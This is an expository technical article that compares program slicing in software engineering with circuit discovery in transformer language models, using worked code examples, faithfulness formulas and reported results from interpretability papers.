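# Program slicing and circuit discovery: extracting the parts that affect an output

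## What a program slice and a network circuit are

Program slicing is a software engineering technique that reduces a program to the statements that affect a chosen variable. Mark Weiser, then at the University of Maryland, developed it around 1980 for debugging. Circuit discovery is a newer machine learning technique that reduces a neural network to the components and connections that support a chosen behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use it as a step towards explaining that behaviour. Both techniques take a computation that is too large to read, focus on one thing it does, and remove as much as possible of what doesn't affect it.

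### Two slices of a word counter

Mastroeni and Zanardini (2016), in *Abstract Program Slicing*, show the idea on a small program, borrowed from Majumdar and colleagues, that counts the lines, words and characters in a block of text. With numbered lines and longer variable names it looks like this:

```
 1  lines = 0
 2  words = 0
 3  chars = 0
 4  in_word = false
 5  while (c = next character) is not end-of-file:
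 6      chars = chars + 1
 7      if c is a space, newline or tab:
 8          in_word = false
 9      else if in_word is false:
10          in_word = true
11          words = words + 1
12      if c is a newline:
13          lines = lines + 1
```

Suppose the text is "to be" on one line and "or not" on the next, with a newline after each. The program ends with `lines` at 2, `words` at 4 and `chars` at 13. Someone who cares only about the line count can delete most of it:

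```
 1  lines = 0
 5  while (c = next character) is not end-of-file:
12      if c is a newline:
13          lines = lines + 1
```

For the word count, this is enough:

```
 2  words = 0
 4  in_word = false
 5  while (c = next character) is not end-of-file:
 7      if c is a space, newline or tab:
 8          in_word = false
 9      else if in_word is false:
10          in_word = true
11          words = words + 1
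```

Both slices still run, and on any text each ends with the same count as the original. The word slice is twice as long because the word count depends on another variable, `in_word`, which records whether the previous character belonged to a word. Line 9 tests `in_word`, and line 11 runs only if the test succeeds. Without line 8, `in_word` would never go back to false after the first letter, and the count would stay at 1.

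Slicing tools find such statements by working backwards. A statement can matter because it sets a value that a later one uses, as line 2 sets the zero used in line 11. It can also matter because it decides whether a later one runs, as line 9 does for line 11. A common method is to draw both kinds of link as edges in a dependence graph, then follow the edges backwards from the statement of interest and keep every statement reached. Tip (1994) credits this method to Ottenstein and Ottenstein in *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques*.

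### Weiser's definition

What exactly must a slice preserve? Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, described the slicing criterion, the specification of what to preserve, as a window onto a program's behaviour. The window consists of a statement and a set of variables, and through it an observer reads the values of those variables just before the statement executes. In the journal version, also titled *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1984) made this formal. Take the program's trajectory, the sequence of values that its variables take during an execution. Given a criterion (i, V), throw out every entry in the trajectory except those at statement i, and from the remaining entries throw out every variable that is not in V. The result is the projection of the trajectory. A slice is then any executable program that meets two conditions:

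1. Deleting zero or more statements from the original produces it.
2. On every input for which the original halts, the slice halts too, and the two projections are identical.

(If statement i has itself gone, the observer of the slice watches at the nearest following statement that survives.)

For the line-count slice, the criterion is the variable `lines` at the end of the program, and the projection on the sample text is a single value, 2. The criterion could instead be `lines` at line 12, inside the loop. The program reaches that line 13 times, once per character, so the projection is a sequence of six zeros followed by seven ones. A slice for this criterion must reproduce the whole sequence, as the four-line slice above does.

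The definition needs the proviso about halting because, as Weiser pointed out, there is no way to guarantee that a slice will run forever whenever the original does. Such a guarantee would require deciding whether arbitrary code halts. Binkley and Gallagher's survey *Program Slicing* gives the example of a program with the assignment `c = 2` after an endless loop. The slice for `c` at that last statement contains only the assignment, so it finishes immediately, while the original never reaches the assignment.

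Apart from that exception, the agreement must be exact. A reduced program that gave the right word count on 99% of texts would not be a slice. Practical tools do err, but only by keeping too much. Weiser's algorithm uses which variables each statement reads and changes, and ignores what the statement computes. It can therefore keep statements that a more precise analysis would drop, but it never drops one that the slice needs. The entire program is always a slice of itself, though not a useful one.

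### One run or every run

Weiser's slices are static: a static slice must be correct for every possible input. Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, observed that a person debugging usually has one particular failing run in hand and wants the cause of that failure. They proposed the dynamic slice, which has to be correct only for a given input. Tip's example of the difference is short:

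```
1  read n
2  i = 1
3  while i <= n:
4      if i is even:
5          x = 17
       else:
6          x = 18
7      i = i + 1
8  write x
```

A static slice for `x` at line 8 has to keep the whole program. A dynamic slice for the input n = 2 can omit line 6, because the loop runs twice, setting `x` first to 18 and then to 17, and the 18 never reaches the output. With n = 3, the original program prints 18 but the slice prints 17. The two agree again for n = 4 and every larger even number, although the definition of a dynamic slice does not guarantee this.

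A dynamic slice can be much smaller than a static one. Korel and Laski ran a 15-instruction sorting program on the array (2, 4), which is already in order, and computed a dynamic slice for the second element at the output. The slice has only two instructions, one that reads the array and one that prints it, because nothing in between assigns to the second element on this run. A static slice must keep the sorting instructions because other arrays need them. Korel and Laski also required more of a slice than the right final value. Up to the point of interest, its statements must execute in the same order and the same number of times as in the original run. Later authors added further options to the criterion.

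*Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trade-off between static and dynamic slicing that has changed little since the 1980s. Static slicing tends to take less computation but may return larger slices than the user needs, while dynamic slicing is more precise but requires running the program and recording its execution.

Debugging remains the standard application. Binkley and Gallagher also list testing, maintenance, program comprehension, merging program versions, and splitting a program to run in parallel, among other uses. In an early trial, Weiser took 19 student-written compilers, each 500 to 900 executable statements long, and computed a slice for every statement that wrote output. After Weiser merged near-identical slices, the statements left in the slices came in unbroken runs of about 12 on average, and slices of the same compiler overlapped a great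 deal. Weiser attributed the overlap to how interrelated the parts of a compiler are. So even in code that people wrote and organised by hand, the statements that affect one output can be scattered among those that affect another.

### A language model as a graph

To cut down a neural network, researchers first need to decide what its parts are, because it isn't written as a list of statements the way a program is. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is higher for tokens more likely to come next. Its two main kinds of component are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model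 on which researchers did much of the early circuit work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

The components pass information through a running total called the residual stream, which starts as one vector for each token. Each component takes the current total as input and adds its output to it. The heads in a layer all receive the same total, x, and the total after them is x plus the sum of their outputs. A head in the ninth layer therefore receives a sum with one term for the original tokens and one for each earlier component.

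Because the terms are separate, one can draw the network as a computation graph. The heads and MLP layers are nodes, and an edge runs from one component to a later one when the first's output is part of the second's input. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note that edges can therefore connect components many layers apart, even though the software that runs the model keeps only a running total of the terms. At the level of detail they chose, the graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

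A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that a researcher proposes as the part that carries out a behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) recounts that in 2020 Olah and colleagues used the word for a set of features (directions in the network's internal space that correspond to something meaningful) and the weighted connections between them. Later researchers applied it to heads and MLP layers, and researchers still disagree about what should count as a component. Conmy and colleagues let the researcher choose, for example by using individual neurons as components or giving every head a separate node for each token position.

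A programmer who slices a program doesn't have to choose its units, because the programming language already defines what a statement is. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. If they are right, removing a head is more like deleting parts of several statements than deleting one whole statement.

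### Ablation on one sentence

The standard example in this literature is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* for what was then, to their knowledge, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end.

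Studying a behaviour requires a task metric, a number computed from the network's output that measures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, with varying names, places and objects. A difference of 3.56 means that the network gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

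The next step is to switch parts off, which researchers call ablation. Deleting a statement from a program leaves a shorter program that runs. A head's output has to be replaced with another value, because later components take in a sum that includes it. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the head's typical output as a kind of constant. They mostly used the head's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Laura gave an apple to". This average keeps the information that a name belongs in this place, but not which name it is.

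A third option is the value that the same component produces on one specific other input. The researcher runs the network on the Anna sentence and stores a head's output, then runs the network on the Mary sentence with the stored value in place of the head's own. If the logit difference drops, the head was carrying something needed for the task. Wang and colleagues did this for the direct route from each head to the output. Replacing any one of three heads caused a large drop. Replacing either of two others raised the logit difference, so those two had been pushing the output away from the right answer.

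The researchers traced back from the three helpful heads and found a circuit of 26 heads that follows an understandable procedure. Some heads detect that one name, John, occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from both occurrences. The heads nearest the output then copy the name that still gets attention, which is Mary. The circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

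### Faithfulness

To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured the logit difference again. It was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full network's 3.56, or 87% of it. They left the MLP layers intact, so this result only tests the choice of heads. It also depends on the values used to replace the ablated heads' outputs. A program slice can run by itself, but a circuit can run only once someone has set the values around it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes this step in its notation, where each circuit defines a function once the researcher has set everything outside it, often to constants.

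Researchers now usually correct the percentage for what is left when nothing of the network's own computation remains. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the task metric, G the full network, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and "empty" the network with every component ablated. The subtraction matters because even a fully ablated network outputs some score for each name, which should not be credited to the circuit.

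Wang and colleagues report a logit difference of 3.56 for the network and 3.10 for the circuit. If the fully ablated network had a logit difference of 0.50, the circuit's faithfulness would be (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50), or about 85%. With a baseline of zero, it would be the original 87%.

A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network on the metric, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty one, but scores can fall outside that range. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that reduce the metric, such as the two heads that lowered the score for the right name. If dropping them raised the circuit's logit difference to 4.00, its faithfulness would be 3.50 / 3.06, or 1.14. A circuit scores below 0 when its components, running among replaced values, favour the wrong answer more than the empty network does. Rai and colleagues report that a circuit they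 had found for addition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −0.17 on a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one of them.

A faithfulness score above 1 fails the standard of slicing just as a score below 1 does, because the output has changed. Circuit researchers accept some change. According to Rai and colleagues, they usually take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on held-out test examples.

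### The proposed correspondence

With the basic terms of both fields in place, the obvious way to match them up is this:

| Program slicing | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|
| Statement | Component (head, MLP layer, neuron) |
| Program | Network |
| Slicing criterion | Task metric |
| Slice | Circuit |

The comparison in the third row is the weakest because a slicing criterion specifies which values must stay the same, while a metric reduces the output to a single number and doesn't specify how much that number may change.

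In *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) presented NNSlicer, a system that applies dynamic slicing to image classifiers. They knew of no earlier study of whether program slicing could work on a neural network. Their paper appeared at a software engineering conference, and circuit research developed largely separately from slicing research. Wang and colleagues took their definition of a circuit from Olah's line of work and adapted their main technique from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating a cause's direct effect from the effect it has through intermediate steps.

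## Whether a task metric is a slicing criterion

A slicing criterion determines which reduced programs count as equivalent to the original. A task metric could serve as a criterion for circuits only if it determines which circuits count as equivalent to the network. Slicing researchers have specified what a criterion must contain, so we can check which of these parts a metric supplies.

### A slice as a pair

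Weiser's slices and Korel and Laski's are two of many kinds. Binkley and colleagues proposed a framework for comparing them in 2006, and Mastroeni and Zanardini later extended it. In this framework, a form of slicing consists of an ordering on programs and a rule that turns each slicing criterion into an equivalence relation on programs. Q comes below P in the ordering if deleting zero or more statements from P gives Q. Q is a slice of P if it comes below P and the two are equivalent under the criterion's relation.

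An equivalence relation on programs is reflexive (every program is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if P is equivalent to Q, then Q is equivalent to P) and transitive (if P is equivalent to Q, and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R). Because of transitivity, a slice of a slice for the same criterion is also a slice of the original, so a programmer can shorten a program in stages without comparing each result with the full version.

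Mastroeni and Zanardini write the criterion as (I, X, O, ψ, A):

- I is the set of inputs on which the slice must be correct: every input for a static slice, just one for a dynamic slice, and the inputs that meet some condition for a conditioned slice.
- X is the set of variables to observe.
- O fixes where and when to observe them: a program point, and which visits to that point count. For the word counter, O could be line 12 on every character, or line 12 on the seventh character only.
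- ψ (psi) is either true or false. If it is true, the slice must also follow the original's execution path, as Korel and Laski required.
- A is the abstraction, meaning the property of the variables to compare. It could be a number's sign, or whether the number is even or odd. In ordinary slicing A is the identity, so the values themselves have to match.

Two programs are equivalent if, on every input in I, observing them in this way gives identical results.

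The abstraction is what Mastroeni and Zanardini added, and it can make slices much smaller. Here is one of their examples, slightly simplified and with some variables renamed:

```
1  read n
2  read total
3  k = 1
4  while k <= n:
5      total = total + 2*k
6      k = k + 1
7  write total
```

The loop adds 2 + 4 + ... + 2n to `total`. Every term is even, so the loop doesn't change whether `total` is odd or even. If only the parity of `total` at line 7 matters, the slice can omit lines 3 to 6. For example, if n is 3 and `total` starts at 5, the original writes 17 and the slice writes 5, which is correct because both are odd.

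Whether a program is a slice for a given property can depend on the choice of inputs. If line 5 were `total = total + k`, the loop would add n(n + 1)/2, which is odd for n = 1. The three-line program would no longer be a static slice for parity, but it would still be a slice if I contained only the inputs where n is a multiple of 4.

Mastroeni and Zanardini intend slicing on properties such as parity to help with debugging. Suppose a programmer finds that a linked list loops back on itself, and wants to know whether the code that inserts new elements caused the loop. An ordinary slice for the list has to keep the insertion code, since that code changes the list. But if inserting an element never creates a loop, a slice for the property "contains a loop" can omit the insertion code, and the programmer can look elsewhere for the bug.

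### Matching the parts to a circuit study

To see how the five parts carry over, it helps to have a particular circuit in view. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that lead a language model to continue a sentence with a person rather than a thing. They paired prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, with prompts such as "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. No single next word is correct, so their metric is the average logit of a large set of nouns for people minus the average logit of a large set of nouns for things. For GPT-2 small, the parts of the criterion match up like this:

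| Part of the criterion | Counterpart in circuit discovery | In the animacy study |
|---|---|---|
| I, inputs | Prompts | 500 prompt pairs for finding the circuit, and others for testing it |
| X, variables | Output scores | The logits of 450 animate and 450 inanimate nouns |
| O, observation points | Token position | The prediction that follows "by the" |
| ψ, same path | Agreement of internal activations | Not required |
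| A, abstraction | The metric's formula | Average animate logit minus average inanimate logit |

The match for ψ is loose because a program can take different paths on different inputs, whereas a transformer runs every component on every prompt. The nearest equivalent would be to require each head in the circuit to produce the same output as it does in the full network. Circuits will often fail this requirement because their heads read a residual stream that contains replacement values. The usual faithfulness scores don't test it, since they compare only final outputs.

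The metric supplies A. It also supplies X and O, because its formula specifies which scores to read and normally the position to read them at. It can't supply I, because the same logit difference on a different set of prompts is a different criterion. Conmy and colleagues define a task by two sets of prompts, one on which the network shows the behaviour and one on which it doesn't. The second set provides the replacement values. The criterion in NNSlicer, the slicing system for image classifiers, also includes inputs, along with output neurons. So a metric together with its prompts is a better counterpart to a slicing criterion than the metric alone.

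The five-part criterion (I, X, O, ψ, A) does not include the replacement values or the tolerance, both of which researchers choose in a circuit study. Punzo and colleagues, for example, accepted the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 85%, and no part of the criterion corresponds to that threshold.

### The argument for the analogy

Someone who wants to defend the analogy could argue as follows:

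1. Circuits have a "part of" ordering, just as subprograms do.
2. A slicing criterion may require a slice to preserve a property of the output instead of its exact value.
3. A task metric, with its prompts, picks out a property of the network's output.
4. Researchers accept a circuit if it preserves that property on those prompts.
5. Therefore a task metric, with its prompts, is a slicing criterion.

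The claim about ordering is true, since one circuit can contain another. But a circuit needs replacement values to run, so the network should be compared with a circuit plus a replacement rule.

Abstract slicing shows that a criterion can preserve a property of a value rather than the exact value. This is the best evidence for the analogy between criteria and task metrics. A slice that preserves only parity discards nearly all of the output, as a metric does. Without abstract slicing, one could object that a criterion keeps exact values and a metric does not.

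A logit difference is a property in the required sense. If the network's scores for "Mary" and "John" are 5 and 2, and the circuit's are 9 and 6, both have a logit difference of 3, just as 17 and 5 are both odd. This property belongs to two scores jointly, which Mastroeni and Zanardini also allow. One of their examples is the sign of the product of two variables.

The argument fails at the fourth step. In slicing, preserving a property means having exactly the same property as the original on every input in I. Circuit researchers usually average the metric over prompts, which can hide differences on individual prompts, and then accept a result that is only approximately the same.

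### What an average can hide

Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, and a circuit has 5 on one and 1 on the other. Both average 3, so a faithfulness score computed from the averages is a perfect 1, although the circuit differs from the network on both prompts. A circuit with differences of 7 and −1 would also score 1, despite giving the wrong name on the second prompt.

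Punzo and colleagues compute faithfulness for each prompt pair and then average, while others average the metric first and then take the ratio. Suppose the metric on two prompt pairs is 4 and 1 for the network, 3 and 2 for the circuit, and 0 for the baseline. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 2.5/2.5, or 1, while averaging the separate ratios, 0.75 and 2, gives 1.375. In the earlier example both methods give 1, so neither reliably prevents errors on different prompts from cancelling out.

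Normalised faithfulness behaves badly on single prompts, which limits the obvious remedy of looking at each prompt separately. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) explains that the worst scores mostly occur on prompts where the network itself shows the behaviour only weakly. If the metric is 0.1 above its baseline in the network and 0.4 above it in the circuit, the faithfulness is 4. If the numbers are 3.0 and 3.3, the faithfulness is 1.1, although the gap is 0.3 in both cases. The paper therefore considers the variation between prompts largely harmless. *Query Circuits* (2025) also reports that the score is unreliable for single prompts from broad datasets such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and proposes a different measure.

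That defence doesn't apply when one compares answers instead of ratios. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares answers for the 26-head circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The circuit's faithfulness in their setup was 0.956, and it chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the network gets right. On prompts the network gets wrong, the circuit made the same mistake only 15.2% of the time. The network makes so few errors on this task that failing to reproduce most of them barely affects an average.

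Errors tend to occur where the network has only a slight preference, so a small discrepancy could flip the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers on which the network's preference was equally slight. The gap narrowed on some other tasks but persisted in every setup they tried for this one. They also searched for missing components and found that adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while lowering agreement by only 0.41 percentage points on prompts the network gets right. The original circuit had therefore left out components that affect the network's answers on some inputs, and a correct slice for those inputs would have to include them.

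### Why a tolerance is not an equivalence

In a trained network, almost any ablation changes the scores a little, so requiring exact equality would leave very little to remove. Researchers need some tolerance, but "within 0.1 of each other" is not an equivalence relation because it isn't transitive. For example, a network might have an average logit difference of 3.00, a circuit 3.08, and a smaller circuit inside it 3.16. The larger circuit is within 0.1 of both the network and the smaller circuit, but the network and the smaller circuit are 0.16 apart.

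Cutting in stages therefore no longer guarantees a circuit that meets the threshold when compared with the full network. With a threshold of 85% and a baseline of zero, a circuit can be 85% faithful to the network, and a smaller circuit 85% faithful to the first, while the smaller one is only about 72% faithful to the network. Small errors can accumulate in the same way when a search method removes edges one at a time.

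One way to restore transitivity is to count two systems as equivalent when their logit differences round to the same tenth. This relation fits the slicing framework as an abstraction. But close values can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so 3.04 and 3.06 are in different classes, while 2.96 and 3.04, which are farther apart, are in the same one. Another option is to compare every circuit directly with the full network. That gives a workable rule for accepting circuits, but it doesn't make the accepted circuits equivalent to one another.

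### Stricter and looser criteria

Mastroeni and Zanardini prove a lemma that makes slices reusable. If one criterion is at least as strict as another, every slice for the first is also a slice for the second. The first is at least as strict if it includes all of the second's inputs, variables and observation points, requires path agreement if the second does, and has a property at least as precise. For example, a slice that gives the exact word count on every text also gives the correct parity of that count on texts of one line. The lemma holds because two programs that agree on every observation also agree on any selection of those observations, and on anything that can be worked out from them.

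If circuits had to match the metric exactly on each prompt, a similar lemma would hold for them, and a circuit that passed on 10,000 prompts would pass on any subset. Matching the average doesn't guarantee this. In the example above, the circuit with logit differences of 5 and 1 has the same average as the network, whose differences are 3 and 3, but its faithfulness on the first prompt alone is 5/3, or about 1.67.

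KL divergence is somewhat better because it is never negative, so differences on separate prompts can't cancel out. If the average over n prompts is at most t, the average over any k of them is at most t × n/k. This guarantee can still be weak, since an average of 0.05 over 100 prompts allows a divergence of 5 on one prompt if the other 99 match perfectly.

If the tolerance applied to each prompt separately, a circuit that passed on a set of prompts would also pass on every subset. But matching a precise property within the tolerance still would not guarantee matching a coarser one. For example, if the network's logit difference on some prompt is 0.05 and the circuit's is −0.04, the two values are within 0.1 of each other, but the higher logit goes to different names.

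### Logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy

If exact matching were required, the common metrics could be ordered from strictest to loosest. Zero KL divergence means that the network and the circuit assign the same probability to every token. Their logit differences are then equal, so both give the same name the higher logit, and both are right or both are wrong. None of these implications holds in reverse.

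| Metric | What an exact match on one prompt preserves | Can prompts cancel out in the average? |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | The probability of every token | No |
| Logit difference | The gap between two scores | Yes |
| Answer agreement | Which answer scores highest | No |
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is right | Yes |

Answer agreement compares the circuit's answers with the network's answers, right or wrong, while accuracy compares them with the correct answers. If, out of 100 prompts, the network gets only prompt 100 wrong and the circuit gets only prompt 1 wrong, both are 99% accurate, but they agree on 98 prompts.

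The mismatch between the network and the circuit with logit differences of 5 and 1 shows up in the KL divergence but not in the average logit difference. If the two names were the only possible answers, the average divergence from the network would be about 0.11, compared with 0 for an exact match. KL divergence also increases when the circuit's logit difference exceeds the network's, whereas a search that only tries to keep the logit difference high will accept such a circuit.

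A drawback of KL divergence is that it also covers parts of the output unrelated to the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compares circuits found by the same search method, Edge Pruning, with a KL objective and with a task-specific one. On the Mary and John task, the method kept about 500 edges on average with KL and about 320 with the task objective. On Docstring, where the model has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, it kept 3,428 edges with KL and 1,749 with the task objective. Similarly, in slicing, a looser criterion allows a smaller slice. But the larger circuits were no better at the task. On Docstring their accuracy was 88%, against nearly 100% for the smaller ones. A circuit that has to approximate the whole distribution can use its edges to match the probabilities of other tokens and still get the answer wrong.

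Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence as their default metric and compared it with the metrics earlier researchers had used for each task. For each metric, they measured how well their search algorithm, ACDC, recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Logit difference gave worse results than KL divergence on the Mary and John task, but the task's own metric worked well on Docstring. No single metric is always best, even when researchers agree on what they are looking for.

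Allowing a tolerance makes the order from strict to loose unreliable. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 0.2 and 3. Circuit A's are 0.3 and 1, and circuit B's are −0.1 and 3. Circuit A gives the same name as the network both times, while circuit B gives a different name on the first prompt. Yet if the two names are the only possible answers, circuit B has a much lower average KL divergence, about 0.006 compared with 0.086. This happens because a small change to a logit difference near zero can flip the answer, while a large change elsewhere may not.

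### When the worse circuit gets the better score

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues studied how often this happens with real circuits. They call it misranking. They ran four discovery methods on four tasks for pretrained language models and on ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small models whose correct circuits are known. They ran each method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time, and set all the resulting circuits for a task to the same size.

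They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task. One score was KL divergence from the full network on 100 validation prompts. The other was how often the circuit gave the network's answer on 100 further prompts. (For one task, which involves completing a year, they counted valid answers instead.) A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better KL score does worse on answers. With replacement values from other prompts, the rates were:

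| Method | Misranked pairs, pretrained models | Average loss in these pairs | Misranked pairs, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 7.2% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 16.2% |

EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of every edge from gradients, ACDC tests edges one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The average loss is how much worse, in percentage points, the circuit with the better KL score did on answers.

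Switching metrics didn't help much. Across all four methods on the pretrained models, the misranking rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities. Geng and colleagues also found misranking without any discovery method, in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs depending on the task, when they made variants of published circuits by swapping some components for others.

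Most of the losses are small. One percentage point is one prompt in 100, and some of the reversals are probably due to chance because the two scores come from different prompts. Among the swapped variants, however, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least five points.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, meaning that a circuit's components compute under unnatural conditions when surrounded by replacement values. They took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the network's own values. In 96 of them, the better circuit then got the better KL score. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the surrounding values, although each pair had up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. It's less clear that distortion explains the disagreement in the table, because the KL score and the answers there both come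 from runs with the same kind of replacement. They differ only in how outputs are compared and which prompts are used.

### Statistical tests of agreement

Instead of choosing a threshold for faithfulness, one can ask whether the differences between circuit and network look like chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed an equivalence test along these lines. For each prompt, let Δ be the circuit's score on the task minus the network's. If the two are equally good, each should beat the other about half the time, so the hypothesis under test is

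|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

With ε = 0.1, a circuit should outscore the network on between 40% and 60% of prompts. Shi and colleagues applied the test to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. All four failed because they did the task worse than the network on most prompts. The Mary and John circuit outscored the network on 24% of prompts, the Docstring circuit on 10%, a circuit that completes years on 7%, and one that continues repeated text on 3%.

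This definition of equivalence is quite far from slicing's. It counts how often the circuit scores higher than the network and ignores by how much. The circuit with logit differences of 5 and 1 scores higher than a network with 3 and 3 on one prompt and lower on the other, so its rate is exactly 50%. A circuit that was 0.001 lower than the network on every prompt would fail. The relation also isn't transitive. A circuit with 2.9 on both prompts scores higher than the circuit with 5 and 1 exactly half the time, but it scores lower than the network on both prompts.

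A perfect copy never outscores the network, so its share is 0%, as far below one half as possible. Shi and colleagues also tested two synthetic circuits from transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from short programs. These circuits come closest to being slices, because they reproduce their models exactly. Shi and colleagues count them as equivalent and note that the sign test doesn't apply to them.

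Passing would also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes if the test detects no difference, which is more likely when there are few prompts. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

They proposed four other tests, which concern the choice of components more than agreement:

- Independence: after removing the circuit, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full network's. Only the circuit for repeated text passed, among the four from trained models.
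- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it. The circuits for repeated text and Docstring passed. About half the edges of the year circuit, and a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, could go without much effect on faithfulness.
- Sufficiency: the circuit should be more faithful than most random circuits of a chosen size. The Mary and John circuit and the year circuit did significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges.
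- Partial necessity: removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random one. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network.

The sufficiency test is probably the most useful of these for judging a faithfulness score, because it provides a random baseline to compare the score with. Slicing doesn't need such a baseline, because a program either agrees with the original on every input in I or it doesn't.

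Such comparisons leave open the problem that a search through many components will find some that look useful by luck. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), a later paper, describes a test for this. The test repeats the whole selection procedure under the assumption that the labels within each pair of examples are interchangeable, and checks whether the real result stands out from the repeated results. Passing it shows that the chosen heads have an unusually large effect for a search of that kind, but not that they are the smallest such set or the only one.

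## What counts as affecting the output in a densely connected network

After a programmer chooses a criterion, a slicer finds the statements that can affect it. In a program, whether a statement can do so is usually a yes-or-no question that a simple graph search can answer. The same search on a trained neural network keeps almost every component, so anyone who wants a small circuit has to ask how much each one affects the output.

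### Following edges backwards

Horwitz, Reps and Binkley (1990), in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, set out the search in detail, building on the Ottensteins' observation that a dependence graph suits slicing. One of their examples adds up the integers from 1 to 10. With one variable renamed and the output written as two lines, it looks like this:

```
1  total = 0
2  i = 1
3  while i < 11:
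4      total = total + i
5      i = i + 1
6  write total
7  write i
```

In its dependence graph, flow edges run from a statement that sets a value to the statements that use it, and control edges run from a test to the statements directly inside its loop or conditional. For example, line 7 has flow edges from lines 2 and 5, because either could have set the value of `i` that line 7 outputs.

To slice for `i` at line 7, the algorithm starts a list containing only that line. At each step it takes a statement off the list, marks it, and adds every unmarked statement that has an edge into it:

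1. Line 7 adds lines 2 and 5.
2. Line 5 adds line 3, since the loop test decides whether line 5 runs.
3. Lines 3 and 2 add nothing new, and the list is empty.

The slice is lines 2, 3, 5 and 7. For `total` at line 6, the same search keeps everything except line 7, because `total` depends on `i` but `i` doesn't depend on `total`.

The search is fast because it follows each edge at most once. Building the graph takes longer. According to Binkley and Gallagher, the worst-case time is proportional to the square of the number of statements. But the edges don't record how large an effect is. If line 4 were `total = total + 0*i`, `i` would no longer affect the sum, but the flow edges into line 4 would still be there.

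### The same search on a network

Zhang and colleagues illustrate NNSlicer, their slicer for image classifiers, on a toy network with two input neurons, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and two output neurons. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 connections. To find the slice for one output, we search backwards from it and reach both neurons in the second hidden layer, then all three in the first, then both inputs. The search can drop only the other output neuron and the two connections into it, so the slice keeps 8 of the 9 neurons and 14 of the 16 connections.

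Static slicing works little better on transformers. The sentence about Mary and John is 14 tokens long, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 12 × 14 = 2,016 nodes if each head at each token position counts as one. The prediction depends only on the residual stream at the last position, so a static slicer can remove the last layer's 12 heads at the other 13 positions, because no later head can carry their output there. All the other nodes can affect the prediction, either directly or through later heads. The slice would therefore keep 1,860 of the 2,016 nodes, or 92%, whereas the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand contains 1.1%.

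By the definition of a static slice, 92% is close to the right answer, but it isn't useful. A slicer may, as a precaution, keep program statements that have no effect. In a trained network, though, nearly every connection has a nonzero weight, and changing it does alter the scores, if only in the fifth decimal place.

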